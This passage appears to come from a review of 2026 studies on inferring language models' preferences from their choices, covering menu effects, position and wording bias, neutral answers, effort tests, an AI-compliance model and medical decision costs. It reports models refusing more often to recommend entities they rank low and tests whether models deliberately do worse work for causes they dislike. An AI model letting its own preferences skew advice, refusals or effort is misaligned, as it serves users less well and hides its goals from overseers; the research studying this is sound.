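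An experiment in the same paper shows that a good fit on pairs is weak evidence about longer menus. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk, at first by teaching it how strongly to prefer one of two portfolios to the other. For one of the target attitudes, a utility function then accounted for 99.97 per cent of the variation in the model's pairwise preferences, but the model scored 0.355 when there was a third portfolio. With a revised version of the training, which also penalised the model for responding to position and to the third portfolio, it scored 0.948. Training can apparently remove much of this menu dependence, at least for one model and one narrow kind of choice.

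Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The task was to label bank customers' queries, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. For each text, the researchers started with the right label and the wrong label that Jev rated most probable, then added a third. Most of the analysis covers the 647 texts for which Jev gave both original labels a non-negligible probability. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so the researchers submitted each menu more than once and subtracted this noise.

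Every kind of added label shifted the odds between the original two. In the two main datasets, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 in log odds, enough to move an even split to 55:45 or 63:37. Even a news topic that got at most 0.1 per cent of the probability shifted the log odds on a bank query by about 0.2. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed the average probability by less than 0.0006, so the list of options caused the shifts, not just the extra text.

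One of the added labels paraphrased the wrong label, which recreates the red bus/blue bus problem. The right label corresponds to the car, and the wrong label and its paraphrase correspond to the two buses.

| Average probability (per cent) | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| Predicted by softmax | 48.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
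| Predicted if the two wrong labels share equally | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Observed | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

Jev was right to violate Luce's axiom here, because listing a wrong answer twice doesn't make it more likely to be correct. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, a small model that scores each label separately. It followed the axiom almost exactly, but its accuracy on a set of contested texts fell from 74.7 to 57.8 per cent when unrelated labels lengthened the list from 2 to 255. Jev's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 62.7 per cent. Treating every violation of the axiom as a fault would therefore favour Kev-4B, even though it lost more accuracy on the longer list.

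Other shifts are harder to justify. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the log odds typically shifted by about 1, and tended to move away from the right label. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all of the menu dependence, but reduced accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

The study can't show whether values depend on the menu, because these tasks have right answers. A new label can also legitimately change what the others mean. For example, "card arrival" covers less once "card delivery estimate" is on the list. The study also didn't directly test the attraction effect, because a label similar to the wrong answer isn't clearly inferior to it the way a decoy is. Adding a similar label lowered the wrong answer's probability, whereas a decoy would have raised it.

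### A treat or a routine purchase

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) kept the options the same and changed the reason for buying. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose between the standard and premium versions of each of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure and others as a practical matter. For instance, the buyer might have just earned a small reward, or might have no special reason to buy.

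All twelve models chose the premium version more often when the purchase was for pleasure, on average more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues theorize that people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when they think of a purchase as a treat. The researchers wanted to know whether models shift for the same reason.

Suppose a fancy jam costs £3 more than a plain one and scores 20 points higher on quality. On an ordinary day, a buyer gives each point a weight of 0.1 and each pound a weight of 1, so the fancy jam's net score is 2 − 3 = −1 and she doesn't buy it. If a treat changes the weights to 0.15 and 0.5, the net score is 3 − 1.5 = +1.5 and she buys it. But a flat bonus of 2.5 for anything fancy would give the same total without changing either weight. Raising the price of the fancy jam by another £2 separates the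 two explanations, because she would still buy it with the new weights (+0.5) but not with the flat bonus (−0.5).

Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities in this way for ten of the models. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes, less sensitivity to price and more to quality, which is close to the 25 per cent expected if the direction of each change were random. So the models reproduce the human shift in choices but not, in general, the mechanism the theory proposes. This counts against using them as stand-ins for people in new situations, although the models were compared with the theory and earlier studies, not with people answering the same questions.

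The models weren't choosing at random. Doubling the premium version's relative price made them choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often.

It is less clear that the shift between treats and routine purchases is a mistake. The prompts are written as if by a user who needs the product, and a user who says she wants a treat has given the model information about what she wants. The payment cue is a better test of whether the models make mistakes. The user pays either with a gift card or from a bank account, and keeps whatever she doesn't spend in both cases, so the payment method is weak evidence of her tastes. The models still chose the premium version 36 per cent more often with the gift card. That was the smallest effect of the five cues, compared with 248 per cent for the reward, so much of the larger effects may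 be a reasonable response to what the user said.

### Position and wording

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears on the list. Buchanan and Foster measured this by showing each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped the second time. If a model picks the first position both times, its choice depended on position. The table gives results for the seven models with public weights, each tested on 180 pairs of each type.

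| Type of pair | Choices decided by position (per cent) | Range across models | Average strength of preference (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both counts | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14.0 | 4.4–20.0 | 4.2 |
| Both have the same estimated utility | 42.0 | 26.7–58.9 | 1.8 |

A constant bonus for the first position would produce this pattern. Suppose the bonus is 0.6 in log odds and the model prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 0.3. X then leads by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 when it is listed first, and Y leads by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 when it is listed first, so the model favors whichever comes first. If the model preferred X by 2, it would favor X in both orders.

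The observer can remove the bonus by taking half the difference between the two leads, here (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3, which is the true preference. This correction fits the view that stable preferences lie behind context effects, and it is easier to make with a model than with a person, who would notice the repetition. The observer has to correct each menu separately, though, because the bonus varies. Qwen3 8B favoured the first position on one set of portfolios and the second on another.

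Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position decided one in seven choices between portfolios that differed in both risk and return. This contradicts their claim that position matters only when two portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequences. Observers learn about a model's attitude to risk from these choices. When one portfolio is better on both counts, the choice reveals almost nothing about that attitude, since anyone who dislikes risk at all would choose the better portfolio.

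Correcting for position also doesn't correct for wording. Buchanan and Foster describe a model's attitude to risk by a number $b$, in the formula

$$V = \mu - b\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is a portfolio's expected return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, both in per cent. A higher $b$ means that the model gives up more return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive $b$, between 0.003 and 0.011, and the researchers conclude that the models have different but measurable attitudes to risk. They then tried two other wordings of the question on the models with public weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, $b$ was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with more neutral wording and 0.00015 when the question looked like a compact table.

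The formula ranks a portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 above one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 40 if $b$ is above 0.0046. By these estimates, Llama is cautious when it reads full sentences and close to indifferent to risk when it reads a table. Llama's estimate varied by a factor of 60 across three wordings, while the estimates for the twelve models with the original wording differed by a factor of less than four. The estimates for most of the other models varied less across wordings, and Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

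When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position effect became larger. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, a factor of about 15. Part of the increase may come from the models becoming more decisive overall, because their sensitivity to the portfolios' returns also rose, but in Llama's case only by a factor of about 5. All of these models are small, and the main results concern answers given in a single token, so they don't show how a large reasoning model would manage someone's savings.

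### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

A forced choice produces a ranking even if the model has no view. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models can also answer "equal preference" or "depends". For each of 24 models, they compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The stated ranking came from asking which of two values matters more. The revealed ranking came from choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action served some of the values at the expense of others.

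When models had to choose in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the researchers allowed the two neutral answers in the first part only, the correlation rose for most models, to about 0.7 for Llama. When they allowed neutral answers in both parts, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

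Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings, which explains much of the pattern. In the first part, models gave neutral answers at least 48 per cent of the time, and some gave almost nothing else. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on half of them, the remaining 60 are probably those where its preferences are firmest, and these predict its choices in the dilemmas better. If it is neutral on 95 per cent, only six pairs remain, which is too few to rank 16 values. The low correlations therefore don't show that models act against their stated values, because there may be too few answers left to compare.

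Anyone who reads a forced ranking as a model's values has to decide what the neutral answers mean. "It depends" may be the right answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, for the reasons Sen gave about apples and manners. It may also be a habit from training that rewarded caution. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It does show that a forced choice hides the difference between a firm preference and no preference, which matters if someone later uses the ranking to predict a model's behavior.

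The researchers also tried to make the models more consistent by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and it lowered the correlation in every Claude model they tested.

### From preferences to effort

A person who prefers one charity to another will usually give it more money and may also work harder to raise funds for it. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models also work harder for outcomes with higher utilities, using the utilities they had fitted. They asked each model to enter a competition with an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

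The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the tasks left room for improvement and that the judges could detect it.

| Comparison | First entry judged better (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome against the ordinary prompt used in the effort test | 48.6 | 45.7–51.4 |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
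| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The first row is based on 8,400 pairs of entries. Larger differences in utility didn't lead to larger differences in quality, even when the models could reason before writing their essays. The models wrote better when urged to, so they were capable of improving. They also wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor.

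This is strong evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives for writing in these seven models, though they may influence other behavior. Developers train models to write well for everyone, and a model that always does a competent job unless told to try harder would produce these results whatever it preferred. Similarly, a translator might care a great deal about which charity gets the prize and still translate no better for it. The harmful outcomes could have had an effect because the models were trained to react to harmful content, rather than because they weigh consequences. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost.

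Preferences carry over to some other tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five frontier models ranked various entities, using two methods that gave highly consistent results. When simulated users asked where to donate, all five gave advice in line with their rankings, and they refused more often to recommend entities they ranked low, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But the rankings hardly affected how well the models did their work. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers found no effect on complex, multi-step tasks.

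Recommending a charity is much like choosing between two charities, so it is less surprising that the ranking predicts a model's recommendations. The difference between advice and effort matters to a developer worried about hidden goals. Biased advice can do harm by itself, but for a model to deliberately do poor work for causes it dislikes, its preferences would also have to affect its effort, and these two studies found little sign of that.

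Even changing the kind of choice can alter the inferred values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' moves in strategic games with their answers to standard one-off questions about sharing. The values inferred from the one-off questions put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment than those inferred from the games. Moves in a game also depend on what a player expects the other to do, so wrong assumptions about those expectations could explain part of the difference. But someone who used the one-off questions to choose an AI negotiator would probably expect it to be more generous than it is.

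### When an AI chooses on someone's behalf

So far the question has been whether a model has preferences of its own. When a person lets an AI choose for her, an observer also has to work out whose preferences the choices reflect. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes the Luce alignment model for this. With probability $\alpha$ the AI follows the person's preferences, and otherwise it follows its own:

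$$P_{AI}(x \mid M) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} u(y)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} v(y)}$$

Here $u$ gives the person's weights for the options and $v$ gives the AI's. The weights are positive, like the exponentials in softmax. Suleymanov calls $\alpha$ the AI's compliance, and calls the AI aligned if $v$ is proportional to $u$.

Suppose a woman's weights for soup, salad and curry are 3, 1 and 1, her AI's are 1, 3 and 4, and $\alpha$ is 0.6.

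| Menu | Who chooses | Soup (per cent) | Salad (per cent) | Curry (per cent) | Odds of soup to salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | The woman | 75 | 25 | – | 3 |
| Soup, salad | The AI for her | 55 | 45 | – | 1.22 |
| All three | The woman | 60 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| All three | The AI for her | 41 | 27 | 32 | 1.52 |

The woman's odds of choosing soup over salad are the same on both menus, as Luce's axiom requires, but the AI's odds differ. Its own preferences favour curry, so when curry is available, those preferences lead it to soup or salad less often, and a larger share of its soup and salad orders comes from her preferences. Suleymanov proves that an AI of this kind satisfies Luce's axiom on all menus only if it is fully compliant, ignores the person completely or shares her preferences.

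If the observer can also see the woman's own choices, the violation reveals $\alpha$. Subtracting her part from the AI's choices has to leave choices that satisfy Luce's axiom, so the odds of soup to salad in what remains must be the same on both menus:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.75\alpha}{0.45 - 0.25\alpha} = \frac{0.41 - 0.60\alpha}{0.27 - 0.20\alpha}$$

When we multiply this out, the $\alpha^2$ terms cancel because her own odds are the same on both menus. That leaves $0.06\alpha = 0.036$, so $\alpha = 0.6$. The observer can then work out $v$ from what remains.

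If the AI's choices match hers exactly, there is no violation to use, so we can't tell whether it shares her preferences or has different ones and complies perfectly. Suleymanov points out that if compliance later falls slightly, an AI that shares her preferences will still choose as she would, but one with very different preferences may start to do harm.

Often the observer sees only the AI's choices. With at least four options, these determine the two sets of weights except in unusual cases, but not which set is the AI's and which is the user's. Suppose a woman likes soup, her AI prefers curry, and it complies with her wishes 60 per cent of the time. The choices would be the same if she liked curry, the AI preferred soup, and it complied 40 per cent of the time. The observer can tell how far the two disagree, but must assume that the AI complies more than half the time, or less than half,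 to tell which preferences are the woman's.

All of this assumes that the AI has no other reason to violate Luce's axiom. The experiments with Jev and with the portfolios suggest that real models violate it for several other reasons, including the presence of near-duplicates and options that nobody wants. If an AI treats two nearly identical soups as one dish, an observer who fits the Luce alignment model to its choices might wrongly infer a second set of preferences. When the woman's own choices are known, the observer can partly check the alignment model by calculating $\alpha$ from each suitable pair of menus. If the values disagree, the alignment model is wrong.

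An AI may also misread the menu and then recommend the best of the options it thinks are there. Suppose the AI still sees everything it saw before when dishes are added to a menu. If it recommends soup from a menu of soup and salad, but curry once curry is added, it must prefer curry to soup, because it saw soup both times. If it recommends soup both times, it may have missed the curry.

Single-dish menus help here, though they would be useless for learning about a person. If the AI recommends curry when curry is the only dish, it has seen the curry, and by our assumption it also sees it on every longer menu that includes it. If the AI passes this test for every dish and never recommends one that isn't on the menu, its choices from pairs determine its ranking. If it recommends pizza when the canteen has only curry, it fails the test, and its other recommendations may not reflect what was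 available either.

### Separating beliefs from costs in medical decisions

A choice under uncertainty also depends on how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. Suppose a model decides that a patient is ill. If it thinks the probability of illness is 20 per cent, a diagnosis of illness is four times as likely to be wrong as a diagnosis of health, so the decision makes sense only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the probability is 60 per cent, the decision makes sense even if missing an illness is only two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. The same diagnosis can therefore come from a model that is very cautious about missing illnesses or from one that is rather careless about it.

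Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking for the probability separately. They tested four models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 (counted twice, with high and with minimal reasoning). Each model read descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or a condition causing fever or crying in young children. In one conversation it estimated the probability of illness, and in another it diagnosed illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then used softmax choice to find the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions. As with utilities and $\beta$ in softmax, only the ratios between these costs can be identified.

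Deferrals narrow down the ratios between losses. Suppose the model assigns illness a probability of 20 per cent and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Diagnosing illness then has an expected loss of 0.8. If the model defers, and softmax noise is small, the loss from deferring must be less than 0.8 and less than a fifth of the loss from a missed illness.

The models' decisions were fairly, but far from perfectly, consistent with their stated probabilities and a single set of penalties for bad outcomes. When the researchers asked the models what penalties they used, the answers didn't match those inferred from their decisions, and the inferred penalties predicted the decisions substantially better. The models also had trouble adopting penalties that a user specified. A hospital that tells a model to treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm therefore can't assume that the model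 will do so, or rely on the model's own answer to check.

The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities in several ways and their results changed little, which makes an accident of wording less likely. A model could still consistently report one probability and act on another, and the calculation would then attribute the difference to its values. To check for this, the researchers give the model the correct probability and compare the change in its decisions with what the inferred costs predict. If its costs also seem to change when it has only received new facts, the original estimate mixed beliefs with values.
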